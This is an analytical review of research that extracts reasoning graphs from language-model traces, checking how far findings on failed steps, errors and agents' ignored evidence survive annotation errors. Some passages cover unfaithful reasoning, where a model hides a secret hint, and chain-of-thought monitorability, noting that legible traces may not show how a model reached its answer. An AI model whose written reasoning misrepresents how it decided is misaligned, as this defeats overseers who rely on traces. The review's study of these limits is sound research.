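Anyone can run an extractor twice and compare the graphs, which is faster than human annotation. If the graphs differ, a result could depend on which one the researchers happened to get, though graphs that match may still be wrong.

The same trace can produce a different graph if the extractor runs again, a different model does the extraction, or the prompt contains different information. Running the source model again, by contrast, produces a new trace. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) show two traces in which Qwen3 235B solves the same logic puzzle, once by a focused route and once by a diffuse one. We can attribute that difference to the source model only if the extractor is reasonably stable.

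### A similarity score for clinical graphs

Patel measured all three kinds of change on graphs of medical reasoning. Patel wanted to find out whether language models have anything like a physician's *diagnostic schemas*, the reusable patterns that experts apply to a familiar kind of case. If models have them, a model's reasoning about two kidney cases should look more alike than its reasoning about a kidney case and a skin case.

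Five models each diagnosed 50 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* under three prompts, which gave 750 traces. The first prompt asked directly for diagnoses and probabilities. The second made the model argue against its leading diagnosis, and the third made it summarise the problem, test each diagnosis and then defend or update it. GPT-5.4 turned each trace into a graph, with 47 nodes and 59 edges on average. Patel grouped the cases into 20 clusters by organ system and similar content.

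The similarity score for two graphs is a weighted average of five parts. Three compare lists of labels using the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of labels the lists share divided by the number of distinct labels across both. The other two compare the form of the graphs. The table shows how the parts add up to the score for dissimilar cases under the third prompt.

| Part | What it compares | Weight | Average for dissimilar cases | Points added |
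|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motifs | How common each kind of link is, such as "finding supports diagnosis" | 0.35 | 0.881 | 0.308 |
| Diagnoses | Labels | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Findings | Labels | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Qualifiers | Labels such as "acute-onset" | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.051 |
| Depth | Share of edges that distinguish between diagnoses | 0.10 | 0.977 | 0.098 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.458 |

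Two graphs can therefore score 0.458 with almost no clinical content in common. Most of that score comes from the graphs' form. The qualifiers add 0.051 because about half the pairs have no qualifiers in either graph, and the score treats two empty lists as identical.

The score doesn't measure whether two graphs link the same pairs of nodes. Suppose that in one graph fever supports sarcoidosis and a rash supports lupus, while in the other fever supports lupus and the rash supports sarcoidosis. Both graphs have the same labels and the same mix of links, so the score is a perfect 1. The score measures how similar two graphs are overall, and it can't replace edge precision and recall.

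### Repetition, a new extractor and shuffled labels

Patel calibrated the score by re-extracting some of the traces. The scores in the last column below use only the three lists of labels, weighted equally, with two empty lists scored 0 instead of 1.

| What was compared | Pairs | Full score | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trace, with and without the correct diagnosis in the prompt | 20 | 0.862 | 0.514 |
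| Same trace, same extractor run again | 10 | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| Same trace, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 0.593 | 0.125 |
| Graphs with randomly shuffled labels | 50 | 0.466 | 0.0006 to 0.0014 |
| Similar cases | 1,325 | 0.456 | 0.0021 |
| Dissimilar cases | 29,300 | 0.458 | 0.0007 |

Shuffled labels already score 0.466, so that is a better baseline than 0. Repeating the extraction with the same extractor scored 0.825, which is 0.359 above the baseline. Using a different extractor scored 0.593, which is only 0.127 above it, or about a third as much. The samples are small, but the gap between 0.825 and 0.593 is at least ten times the standard error of either figure.

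The labels-only score of 0.432 for repetition understates how much of its own content GPT-5.4 reproduced, because part of the shortfall comes from the scoring. Of the 750 graphs, 587 have no qualifiers, and each of these scores only 2/3 when compared with an exact copy of itself, since the empty lists count as 0. With the dataset's mix of graphs, perfect repetition would average about 0.74.

The Jaccard index is also lower than the share of labels that two partly matching lists of equal length have in common. If neither graph has qualifiers, a score of 0.432 means that the lists of findings and diagnoses have an average index of 0.65. Two lists of equal length with that index share about 79% of their labels. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 share about 32%. Some of their disagreement is probably in wording, because one extractor may write "lymphadenopathy" where the other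 writes "swollen lymph nodes", and the index counts these as different labels.

### Do the models really lack diagnostic schemas?

Patel found no sign of schemas. Across all models and prompts, similarity averaged 0.475 within clusters and 0.472 between them. None of the 15 model-prompt combinations showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

Unstable extraction probably isn't the main explanation for the weak resemblance, though Patel acknowledges that it could hide a real one. An extractor that repeats most of its labels would weaken a strong resemblance without reducing it to almost nothing. Patel also tested whether graphs shared more labels when the correct diagnoses were closer in meaning, and found a correlation of 0.118. The standard correction for an unreliable measure divides the correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability. With 0.43 as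 a rough stand-in for the reliability, the correlation rises to 0.18, which is still weak.

Matching labels is a bigger problem. The extraction prompt requires findings in the trace's own words, so labels from two extractions of one trace can match exactly, but traces about different patients will rarely phrase a finding the same way. Patel tried matching findings by meaning, which raised the overlap within clusters only from 0.002 to 0.003. The threshold for a match may have been too strict to pair "proteinuria" with a specific urine protein measurement.

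Another of Patel's results suggests that the score misses content that two traces must share. When two different models diagnosed the same case, their graphs had an average similarity of 0.488 if both were correct and 0.484 if both were wrong. Both figures are barely above the 0.472 for cases in different clusters, even though the two models had read the same case description and, when both were correct, had named the same disease. Because 0.488 and 0.484 are nearly equal, Patel concludes that accuracy and the structure of reasoning are separate. A simpler explanation is that the score is barely affected by which patient a trace is about. If so, it was unlikely to detect that two patients were similar.

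The null result is therefore weak evidence about how the models reason, and Patel limits the claim to schemas detectable in these graphs. Comparing labels alone gave slight evidence against the null result. Similar cases had more in common than dissimilar ones in all 15 combinations, and seven of the differences were significant.

### Agreement at each stage of extraction

Comparing graphs by meaning gives much higher agreement. *HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) combines a successful and a failed attempt at the same problem into one graph to find the step where the failed attempt went wrong. The small model Qwen3-8B divides both attempts into steps, merges steps that do the same thing in both, and draws the dependencies. Three other models redid each stage for 200 problems, and a further model matched the results, allowing for differences in wording.

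| Stage | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing into steps | 88.6% | 92.2% | 84.9% |
| Merging equivalent steps | 76.3% | 83.1% | 82.0% |
| Drawing dependencies | 89.6% | 85.7% | 84.3% |

The figures are F1 scores against Qwen3-8B's output. Merging has the lowest agreement because it requires deciding whether two differently worded steps are the same operation. Patel's label matching skips this decision.

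Each model received the same input as Qwen3-8B at every stage, so a disagreement about steps could not carry over into the dependencies, as it would in ordinary use. If the disagreements compounded, agreement on the finished graph would be around 60%. This is a rough estimate, because some disagreements about steps would not affect the edges.

Agreement is higher still when the steps are fixed and the trace is short. Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash the same Qwen3-30B solutions and the same extraction prompt. Their edges agreed with F1 scores between 0.919 and 0.945. Qwen3-30B had been told to write three to ten numbered steps where possible, each with a stated result, so the extractors only had to decide which results each step used.

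These scores are far above the 0.646 for ReasoningFlow's best extractor, but that figure compares a model with people on longer traces and includes edge labels. Models may also agree with one another more than with people because they make the same mistakes.

A restricted vocabulary can also remove disagreements about wording. Berdoz and colleagues extract claims about grid puzzles, such as "The cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9". Fixed rules find some of these claims, language models add others, and a program then checks the claims against the puzzle. Once a claim is in standard form, two extractors can't word it differently, but they can still miss it or give it different premises. This method would be harder to use in most subjects, because their rules are less complete than a puzzle's.

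The format of the trace may matter more than the choice of extractor. Liu and colleagues measure *unfaithfulness* as the share of the source model's reliance on earlier steps that goes to steps the graph doesn't list as premises. For the final answer, unfaithfulness was 2.8%, 2.7% and 2.7% with the three extractors. It was 9.2% when the source model instead wrote freely and DeepSeek V4 Pro divided the text into steps. The wording of the solutions changed as well as the steps, so extraction alone doesn't explain the difference.

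### Which findings survive a new extractor

Researchers usually want a statistic rather than a graph, and some statistics are much more stable than others when the extractor changes. Lee and colleagues replaced their Gemini extractors with GPT-5.1 on DeepSeek-R1's traces for AIME problems. Liu and colleagues repeated their main analyses on a standard set of mathematics problems with GPT-6.1 Terra in place of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

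| Quantity | Original extractor | New extractor |
|---|---|---|
| *Lee and colleagues* | | |
| Errors that lead to no answer | 89.3% | 89.7% |
| Errors that lead to a correct answer | 3.7% | 9.2% |
| Errors that lead to a wrong answer | 7.0% | 1.1% |
| Correct steps among those the trace approves | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| Correct steps among those the trace rejects | 49.1% | 63.2% |
| *Liu and colleagues* | | |
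| Correlation between the answer's unfaithfulness and the model's uncertainty about it | 0.644 | 0.652 |
| Rise in the answer's unfaithfulness after a secret hint of the answer | 1.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Rise in overall unfaithfulness after a secret outline of the solution | 1.3 points | 0.2 points |

The finding that most errors never reach an answer is almost the same with both extractors, but the results for the remaining errors differ. In the Gemini graphs, 65% of the errors that reached an answer reached a wrong one, compared with only 11% in GPT-5.1's graphs. The two extractors therefore support opposite conclusions about whether an error is dangerous once the model builds on it.

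Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 misses more edges. That can't be the whole explanation, because missing edges should also have left more errors unconnected to any answer, and that share hardly changed. The sample is also small. The Gemini graphs contain 215 errors from at most 30 traces, and 15 of those errors led to a wrong answer. A few edges in one or two traces could account for much of the change.

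The longer a path is, the more likely an extractor is to miss one of its edges. Suppose an extractor finds each true edge with probability 0.92, and a single path of five edges links an error to the answer. The extractor recovers the whole path only 66% of the time, or 12% of the time if the probability is 0.65. Wrong edges can also create false paths, so the total number of errors connected to the answer may stay about right while the particular errors change.

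For the same reason, the similar rates of unused errors, 89.3% and 89.7%, don't show that the two extractors agree about *which* errors are unused. If each extractor labeled errors as unused at random at those rates, the two would still agree on 81% of all errors. Lee and colleagues don't report agreement on individual errors.

After the swap, steps approved in the trace are still correct more often than steps rejected in it, but the gap shrinks from 29 points to 15. One possible reason is that the judging model assesses each step's correctness using only nearby steps in the graph, so a new graph can change the verdict on a step as well as its links.

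Liu and colleagues describe their results as consistent with their main conclusions. That description is fair for the secret hint, where the source model received the answer and an instruction not to mention it, but generous for the secret outline, whose effect almost vanished on these problems. The rise was 0.2 points, which is smaller than the standard error of either average used to calculate it.

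The researchers also measured *inefficiency*, the share of the model's reliance that goes to steps off the path to the answer. When they told the model to avoid redundant reasoning, inefficiency fell from 35.6% to 17.7% in DeepSeek V4 Pro's graphs and from 24.7% to 17.7% in GPT-6.1 Terra's. Both extractors' graphs show a fall, but the fall is about 60% smaller in Terra's.

Neither starting figure is typical, since inefficiency averaged about 8% across all the original solutions. The comparison left out solutions whose graphs had no off-path steps, because a third condition required the model to expand on such steps. If an extractor missed an edge and wrongly put a step off the path, the error could bring that solution into the sample. Some of the fall in inefficiency would then occur under any new prompt, because the new solution's graph might not contain the same error.

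### When the extractor is the source model

Using one model for both jobs is convenient, and it can happen in two quite different ways. In a *fresh context*, the model receives the trace as a document, just as another extractor would. It has no record of having written the text, although it may find the style familiar. In the *same conversation*, the model has just committed itself to an answer and must now explain how it got there. Some services also remove the reasoning from earlier turns, which would leave the model to reconstruct its steps from the final answer.

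A third option is to have the model cite its premises while it writes, as Ling and colleagues did with GPT-3.5. This avoids hindsight, since the rest of the trace doesn't exist yet, but citing premises also changes the trace.

*Self-preference* is the most obvious danger. A model might rate its own text too favourably, for instance by leaving the abandoned list in S1 out of the graph or colouring it as a success. *Shared blind spots* are harder to detect. A model that counts the multiples of 15 twice without correcting the error may well mark the same sum as correct when it reads the trace again. This would affect labels for errors more than labels for abandoned steps, because abandoned steps are usually visible in the text. Another model from the same developer, or one with similar training data, could have the same blind spots.

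Feng and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet both as the extractor and as one of the source models. When they chose the trace with the lowest Failed-Step Fraction, they were in effect using Claude to select among its own traces. Each extraction was a separate request, so Claude extracted the graphs from its own traces in a fresh context.

Self-preference is less of a problem when selecting among Claude's own traces. If Claude marked 20% fewer failed steps in every one of them, their ranking would stay the same. The same bias would distort a comparison with another source model, because Claude's traces would look cleaner than they were. Blind spots could also change the ranking of Claude's own traces, since they may affect some traces more than others. Better accuracy after selection would show that the labels help choose traces, but a second extractor would have to label the same traces to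 show whether Claude treats its own work differently.

Patel had the same overlap, since GPT-5.4 wrote 150 of the 750 traces and extracted the graphs from all of them. The graphs' summary statistics did not differ between source models. GPT-5.4 also did not appear to make its own reasoning look more consistent. Under the third prompt, the graphs of its own traces had the lowest within-cluster similarity of any source model, at 0.452, compared with 0.457 to 0.474 for the others.

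These checks would reveal a large bias in the size or general form of the graphs, but not a tendency to omit weak arguments and add an equal number of strong ones. The 20 traces that Claude Opus 4.7 re-extracted could help, but if they were spread evenly over the source models, only four came from GPT-5.4.

The comparison by Zhu and colleagues comes closer to a direct test, although they don't present it as one. In their mathematics and coding experiments, Qwen3-8B both wrote the attempts and built the graphs. If the 200 problems came from those experiments, the 76% to 92% agreement is between the source model's graphs of its own attempts and the graphs that Claude, Gemini and GPT built from the same attempts. That would rule out a large self-preference effect. Detecting a smaller one would require knowing how well the other three models agree with each other. If they agreed on 95% of the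 dependencies, Qwen3-8B would be the outlier, but if they agreed on 85%, its graphs would match theirs about as well as theirs match each other.

Zhu and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B name the faulty step in its own solutions and try again. On 500 mathematics problems, the retries corrected 39 wrong answers and spoiled 27 right ones, a net gain that could be chance. When a model trained specifically to locate errors named the faulty step instead, the retries corrected 69 and spoiled 42. The trained model appears to be another copy of Qwen3-8B, so the original may struggle because it is bad at finding errors rather than because it favours its own solutions. Either way, a small model's account of where it went wrong is a poor basis for labelling errors. Recognising an abandoned step should be easier, but this experiment didn't test that.

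### What the extractor knows about the answer

Every extractor that reads a complete trace has some hindsight. It needs this to identify failed steps, since nothing in the opening words of S1 shows that the model will give up its list. But hindsight is harmful when it changes the description of an earlier step. S4 gives 52 as the answer with no sign of doubt, but an extractor that has already read S7 might describe 52 as a provisional total.

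Information from outside the trace is more dangerous. Suppose two traces each have ten steps, two of which the model abandons, but only one trace ends in the right answer. An extractor given this information might use a looser standard for failure in the other trace and mark a third step as failed. The Failed-Step Fractions would then be 0.2 for the trace with the right answer and 0.3 for the other, and the researcher would find a link between failed steps and wrong answers that the extractor had created.

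Patel's prompt included the correct diagnosis, to help GPT-5.4 decide which way the edges should point. When Patel removed it and re-extracted 20 traces, the new graphs had a similarity of 0.862 to the old ones, and the final diagnosis was the same in all 20. Since repeating the extraction with an unchanged prompt gave 0.825, the diagnosis had no visible effect beyond ordinary variation. (The higher figure doesn't mean that removing the diagnosis helped, because a difference of 0.037 could easily be chance in samples of this size.)

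That is reassuring about the graphs as a whole but not about individual edges. If the correct diagnosis led GPT-5.4 to change one edge from "argues against" to "supports" in a graph with 59 edges, the similarity score would fall by less than 0.01. A few such changes, all in favour of the correct diagnosis, would barely lower the score but could matter a great deal in a study of how models weigh evidence. Finding them would require comparing the edges one by one and counting how many changed in each direction.

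Leaving the answer out of the prompt doesn't always keep it from the extractor. Feng and colleagues withheld the correct answers from Claude, but a capable model can often solve the problem itself while it reads. Stronger extractors should be better at finding premises, but they are also harder to blind to whether the trace succeeded. The source model will often repeat its original mistake. It is then less likely than a stronger outside model to look for extra failures in its own wrong traces, but only because it hasn't detected that they are wrong.

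## What have extracted graphs shown, and could annotation errors explain it?

If signs that a trace went wrong influence which steps the extractor labels as failed, the labeling itself could create a correlation between failed steps and wrong answers. This matters most for Feng and colleagues, whose main finding is that correlation. Studies of erroneous steps, scientific agents and failure prediction depend more on the graph's edges, so missed edges are the greater risk for them.

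### Failed steps and correct answers

Feng and colleagues tested ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three sizes of Qwen 3, on 300 problems from American mathematics competitions (the HARP dataset) and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). Each model answered every question 16 times. To remove the effect of question difficulty, the researchers subtracted the question's average Failed-Step Fraction from each trace's fraction, did the same for correctness, and correlated the results. For example, if ten of a question's 16 traces are correct and the average fraction is 0.15, a correct trace with a fraction of 0.10 scores −0.05 for failed steps and +0.375 for correctness.

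In all ten models and on both datasets, traces with a lower Failed-Step Fraction were significantly more likely to be correct. This link was clearest on the harder mathematics problems, and the depth of the first failed step hardly mattered. Trace length and the share of review were less consistent predictors of correctness. More than a dozen other graph statistics predicted correctness less well, and most of them worked only for mathematics. Extraction errors may partly explain this, because most of those statistics depend on the graph's edges, while the Failed-Step Fraction depends only on the colours. If the edges contain more mistakes than the colours, statistics based on edges will look weaker than they are.

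Sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, could also explain some, but not all, of the link between dead ends and wrong answers. The researchers generated traces at four temperatures, and a high temperature might cause more of both. But Claude's traces all had the same temperature and still showed the link.

In a second test, each model produced 64 traces for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, and the researchers kept the trace with the lowest fraction for each problem. This raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over a random choice, or about 1.5 to 4 problems, which was more than selecting by length or review did. The published error bars understate the uncertainty because they come from resampling the traces but not the problems. The method's improvement of every model's accuracy on the 198 science questions is firmer evidence.

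When Feng and colleagues repeated the selection test on 180 other HARP problems, it worked for Claude, Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek R1, but for Qwen, choosing the shortest trace or the one with the least review reduced accuracy to zero. They left this test out of their main results and suspect that the problems were in Qwen's training data. But Qwen should be able to answer memorised problems correctly in short traces, so a technical fault such as empty or cut-off traces seems at least as likely.

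### Was the extractor reacting to wrong answers?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no answer key, but it extracted the graphs from the source model's full reasoning, which usually contains the final answer. Feng and colleagues point out that Claude was the weakest of the models at the AIME problems, so it was not a strong judge of other models' solutions. They also mention traces in which Claude coloured every step as successful even though it could detect that the answer was wrong. These traces show that Claude could judge the steps separately from the answer, but not how often it did.

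A model that can't solve a problem may still detect that a trace ends in a guess or that an answer doesn't fit the question. It wouldn't have to do this often to produce the reported gains. Suppose half the traces on a problem are correct and the true Failed-Step Fraction is unrelated to correctness. If the extractor detects a third of the wrong traces and marks enough extra failures in them to keep them from being selected, 50 correct traces and 33 wrong ones remain out of every 100. Accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, a gain in the middle of the reported range.

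The selection test therefore shows that the labels help predict whether an answer is correct, but not that failed steps cause wrong answers. Feng and colleagues call it causal evidence because they changed the rule for choosing an answer. But changing that rule only affects which finished trace is chosen, not the steps or the answer in any trace.

*ARBOR* (2026) uses failure labels that depend less on a model's judgment. It represents a trace as a tree of reasoning states and uses *oracles*, which are task-specific checks, to determine whether a solution is still reachable from a given branch. Leaving a branch counts as a failure only if a solution was still reachable from it. The Failed-Step Fraction doesn't distinguish this mistake from justifiably leaving a dead end.

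### Deleting failed branches

Feng and colleagues also edited the traces themselves. They took 80 wrong HARP traces from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from GPT-oss-120B, and cut each one off at the end of a failed branch. They made three versions of each cut trace, with the failed branch kept, deleted, or replaced by a short summary, and had the source model continue each version eight times. They did this separately for the first and last failed branch in each trace, for a total of 11,520 continuations.

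| Source model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

The figures show the share of continuations that reached the correct answer. Deleting the failed attempt raised this share by 8 to 14 percentage points. In three of the four rows, replacing the attempt with a summary kept at least four fifths of the gain, which suggests that the detailed text of the attempt lowered accuracy, rather than the knowledge that it had failed. In the other row, the summary kept less than a fifth of the gain.

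This experiment partly addresses the concern about the extractor. All the traces were wrong, so the labels could not have helped by separating wrong traces from right ones, and deleting the marked text changed what the source model did next. But Claude had read each trace, including its wrong answer, before marking the failed steps. If it tended to mark the steps that led to that answer, deleting them removed the mistake itself. The gain could then mean that abandoned attempts mislead a model, as Feng and colleagues conclude, or only that errors mislead it.

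The choice of wrong traces creates another problem. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in half its attempts, and the researchers pick a failed one. Something in that text led the model to the wrong answer, so deleting almost any long passage might move its success rate back towards 50%. Ruling this out would require deleting successful passages of the same length, and the researchers report no such control.

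The table offers some indirect evidence that it matters whether a trace stops in a failed attempt. The version with the last branch deleted usually keeps more text than the one that stops after the first failed branch, so it would do worse if any text from a wrong trace did harm in proportion to its length. But the accuracies are similar, at 23.8% and 20.9% for DeepSeek R1 and 27.3% and 28.1% for GPT-oss-120B. The comparison is not clean, because the first and last failed branches are the same in a trace that has only one.

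The reported standard deviations, 0.7 to 1.7 points, are about what random variation between continuations would produce, so they probably leave out the uncertainty from having only 80 or 160 traces. There is also no test on correct traces, where a dead end may be useful because it rules something out. The average effect of deleting failed branches could be smaller than the table suggests, and the effect could be negative for some traces.

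### What happens to erroneous steps

A mistake in a trace does not always affect the answer. Lee and colleagues had a model judge which reasoning steps in their mathematics and science traces were wrong, then followed the edges forward from each wrong step. In the three reasoning models, 79.6% of the errors had no path to a conclusion, 6.0% had a path to a correct answer and 14.4% had a path to a wrong one.

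These percentages match an unweighted average over six combinations of model and dataset, one of which has 61 errors and another 3,398. Pooling all 8,134 errors instead gives 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%, so the weighting makes little difference to the main finding.

The graphs also suggest a reason for it. Reasoning models often check a step soon after writing it. Lee and colleagues counted 19.1 of these local checks per trace, compared with 6.1 checks of a whole answer. Among steps that the model explicitly corrected, 64% were right before the correction and 84% were right after it. The corrected versions were also more likely to lead to a correct final answer (20% against 5%).

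Missing edges would inflate the share of unused errors, because one missing edge can break the chain from an error to the answer. If an extractor finds each edge with probability 0.8, independently of the others, a single chain of five edges survives with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

Two thirds of such errors would look unused. If every error that mattered were connected in this way, the true share of errors that reach a conclusion would be 62% rather than the apparent 20.4%, which would reverse the finding.

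In real graphs, an error is usually less likely to lose its connection to the answer than it would be with a single five-edge chain. An error that reaches the answer by two separate five-edge chains has a 0.55 probability of keeping at least one of them, and many chains are shorter than five edges. Lee and colleagues inspected 30 of the unused errors to find out how much missing edges matter in practice.

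| Why the error was unused | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model tried a different strategy | 12 |
| The model corrected the step soon afterwards | 10 |
| The step belonged to an assumption that the model rejected | 3 |
| The step was irrelevant to the solution | 2 |
| The extractor had missed an edge | 3 |

If 62% of errors were really used, missing edges should explain more than half of the 30 cases, and finding only three such cases would be extremely unlikely. Three in 30 is a rate of 10%, which would lower the share of unused errors from 79.6% to about 72%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%, which would put the share of unused errors between 58% and 78%. The inspectors may also have overlooked some missing edges.

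In the separate check of 153 steps flagged as errors, 80.4% were clearly or somewhat wrong and the other 19.6% were not. If a judge wrongly flags a correct step that leads to a correct answer, that step is counted among the 6.0% of errors that supposedly led to one. False flags are about three times as common as steps in that group, so the group might contain hardly any real errors. The graphs are therefore weak evidence that models reach right answers from wrong premises.

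The finding about unused errors is stronger. Even if every false flag belonged to the unused group, about 75% of the real errors would be unused. Allowing for the 10% rate of missing edges lowers this to 65%. It drops to just under half only if that rate is also at the top of its plausible range. Replacing the extractor on one set of traces barely changed the unused share, although it reversed the balance between correct and wrong answers among the errors that were used.

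These calculations treat extraction mistakes and judging mistakes as separate, but an extraction mistake can cause a judging mistake. Because the judge relied on the graph for context, a missing premise could make a sound step look unsupported. If the extractor also missed the step's outgoing edges, the sound step would be counted as an error that no later step used. The judge may also have missed errors that reached the answer, because subtle errors that the source model never noticed are more likely to survive and are probably harder to spot.

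### Do scientific agents ignore their evidence?

Ríos-García and colleagues found that the agent ignored evidence in 68% of the traces they graphed. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and in 71% it never revised a belief. Good practice was less common. In 26% of traces, a test refuted a hypothesis and led the agent to form a new one, and in only 7% did the agent run several independent tests of the same hypothesis.

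Most of the breakdowns in this list are missing edges, and the good practices are patterns of edges that have to be present. An extractor that misses edges will therefore make an agent look worse by overcounting breakdowns and undercounting good practices, and this extractor had instructions to omit doubtful edges.

A trace counts towards the 68% if its graph contains even one piece of evidence with no outgoing edge. This makes the figure sensitive to the number of tool calls. Suppose an agent uses all its evidence, but the extractor fails to link 5% of the items to anything. A trace with 22 pieces of evidence will then contain at least one apparently ignored item with probability

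1 − 0.95²² = 0.68

This doesn't show that the real finding is an artefact, but an extractor could produce the headline figure while handling 95% of the evidence correctly. The differences between agents fit the same explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to make the most tool calls and had one of the highest rates of ignored evidence, at 81%. The rate was 77% for GPT-4o and 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. (The text of the appendix gives 88% for both Claude and GPT-4o, which contradicts its own table.)

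The schema can also misrepresent an agent's reasoning even when the extractor follows it perfectly. Every reply from a tool counts as evidence, including a confirmation that a file has been saved. Evidence may point to a hypothesis, a judgment or a commitment, but not to another test or to the final answer. If an agent retrieves a crystal structure and passes it straight to a simulation, the schema has no edge to show that the agent used the result unless the agent first comments on it. Ríos-García and colleagues automatically delete edges of forbidden types, and their logs record 2,822 disallowed combinations.

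This would affect routine workflows most, because the output of one tool often goes directly into the next in those tasks. Ignored evidence was indeed most common there (82% of traces) and least common where the agent had to form and test hypotheses (60%). The researchers take the high rates in every kind of task as a sign that agents don't adapt their reasoning to the problem, but the schema seems a likelier explanation for much of the 82%.

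Graphs of long traces may also be missing edges because the extractor read the traces in windows of 20 messages, each starting 15 messages after the last. The first window covers messages 1 to 20 and the second covers 16 to 35. If a tool result appears in message 15 and the agent first mentions it in message 21, no window contains both. The extractor would miss the edge from the result to the mention unless the list of nodes it received with each window included nodes from outside that window.

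Ríos-García and colleagues also conclude, from task scores on more than 25,000 runs rather than from the graphs, that the choice of model matters far more to an agent's success than the software around it. Even the best agents scored below 60% on the broadest versions of two hypothesis-driven tasks. The agents may well neglect evidence often, but the 68% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often.

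### Predicting failure from structure alone

Banfi and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict from a trace's graph whether the trace ends in the right answer. The network's inputs are each step's position and number of links, and the type and strength of each edge, but none of the text. They trained and tested it on GPQA science questions, separately for each of three source models.

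| Source model | Length only | Tree (LCoT2Tree) | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

The graph is the best predictor each time, but length alone comes within 3 to 8 points of it. The graph beats the tree by about 2 points, which is no more than the usual variation between test splits for the one model with reported variation. On macro F1, a stricter measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, the graph scored 62.0% for the first model but 51.5% for MiMo, where random guessing would score about 50%.

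The network was more useful for choosing among five traces on the same question. On MMLU-Pro, a broader set of exam questions, it raised accuracy from 43.2% to 54.5%, while a model trained to score whole answers reached 50.8%. A perfect selector would have reached 68.3%.

The network's input contains no text, but Llama-3.1-8B was given the problem and both steps when it chose each link's type and strength. If it called a link "inference" when a step looked sound and something weaker when the step looked doubtful, the graph would include its assessment of the reasoning. In an experiment on the 7B model's traces, Banfi and colleagues kept the links but hid their types, and accuracy fell from 70.5% to 66.1%, about the same as with length alone. Most of the graph's advantage over length therefore depends on the link types, which could reflect Llama's assessment of the text.

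The same experiment is too noisy for finer conclusions. Hiding only the "inference" label reduced accuracy to 63.0%, a bigger drop than hiding every label caused. The check of 95 edges against human annotation doesn't help much either, because its three traces all came from the 14B model.

Some evidence suggests that the patterns are not specific to one model. A network trained on MiMo's traces scored 60.7% (macro F1) on the 7B DeepSeek model's traces, close to the 62.0% scored by a network trained on that model's own traces. But Llama produced all the graphs, so the shared pattern could partly come from how Llama annotates. A similar network used to identify individual steps containing mistakes found only about 8% of them, so the graph structure reveals little about whether a particular step is correct.

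### Errors that depend on the trace

Random annotation errors usually shrink a real difference between correct and wrong traces, but systematic errors can create a false one. For example, an extractor might find 80% of failed steps and wrongly mark 5% of the others, at the same rates in correct and wrong traces. If the true Failed-Step Fraction is 0.20 in correct traces and 0.30 in wrong ones, the extractor will measure 0.20 and 0.275, so the difference shrinks by a quarter but keeps its direction.

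Now suppose that the true fraction is 0.20 in both groups, but the extractor can detect wrong answers and, in those traces, wrongly marks 10% of the other steps. It will measure 0.20 in correct traces and 0.28 in wrong ones. A larger sample averages out random errors but not this bias, so with about 80,000 traces even a small bias would be statistically significant. It is also much harder to correct than random error, because the correction requires knowing the size of the bias in each group.

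Length is a common source of such bias. Longer traces on the same question are usually less accurate, so an annotation error that becomes more common with length will also be more common in wrong traces. Banfi and colleagues associate wrong answers with overloaded steps, which draw on many earlier ones. If Llama wrongly linked 5% of unrelated pairs, step 20 would gain about one false incoming edge and step 100 about five. Longer traces would then appear to have more overloaded steps even if their reasoning were no worse.

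The same problem affects comparisons of unused errors. In three of the four sets of traces from two models without reasoning training, Lee and colleagues' graphs show 29% to 39% of errors as unused, a much lower share than for the reasoning models. The exception was DeepSeek-V3 on AIME, at 90%. Reasoning models do abandon more lines of work, which would explain the difference, but they also write longer traces, with longer chains that an extractor can break by missing a link.

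Annotation errors can also make source models look more alike than they are. Lee and colleagues compared how often each combination of node and edge labels occurred in different models' graphs. On a scale where 0 means identical, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3 differed by 0.083, while the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 differed by only 0.010. The difference between the first pair shows that the pipeline doesn't make all traces look the same. But some of the resemblance between the reasoning models could come from the cheaper extractor that took over after failures, if it handled mostly long traces.

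Feng and colleagues compare traces from one model on one question, which avoids most biases that come from the source model or the subject, but not those that come from length or correctness. If the extractor condenses long traces and leaves out some dead ends, long traces, which are more often wrong, would appear to have fewer failed steps than they do. The true link between failed steps and wrong answers would then be stronger than the reported one. If the extractor tends to find extra failures in traces with wrong answers, the true link would be weaker than reported. The published results can't distinguish between these two biases.

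## Does the graph show how the model reached its answer?

Even an error-free graph of the counting example would show only that 52 and 6 are written in S7 as the grounds for 46, not whether the model needed those numbers or had already reached 46. The arrows record *textual dependence*, meaning which steps are written as support for which others. *Causal dependence* is how much the model's output would have changed without a step, and even a perfect reading of the trace can't establish it.

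A clearly written trace doesn't necessarily show how the model reached its answer either. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores traces for legibility, and under its definition a trace can be legible even if it is uninformative about the model's final output. Its other score, coverage, measures whether a person could follow the written steps to the same answer, but the model may have reached that answer another way.

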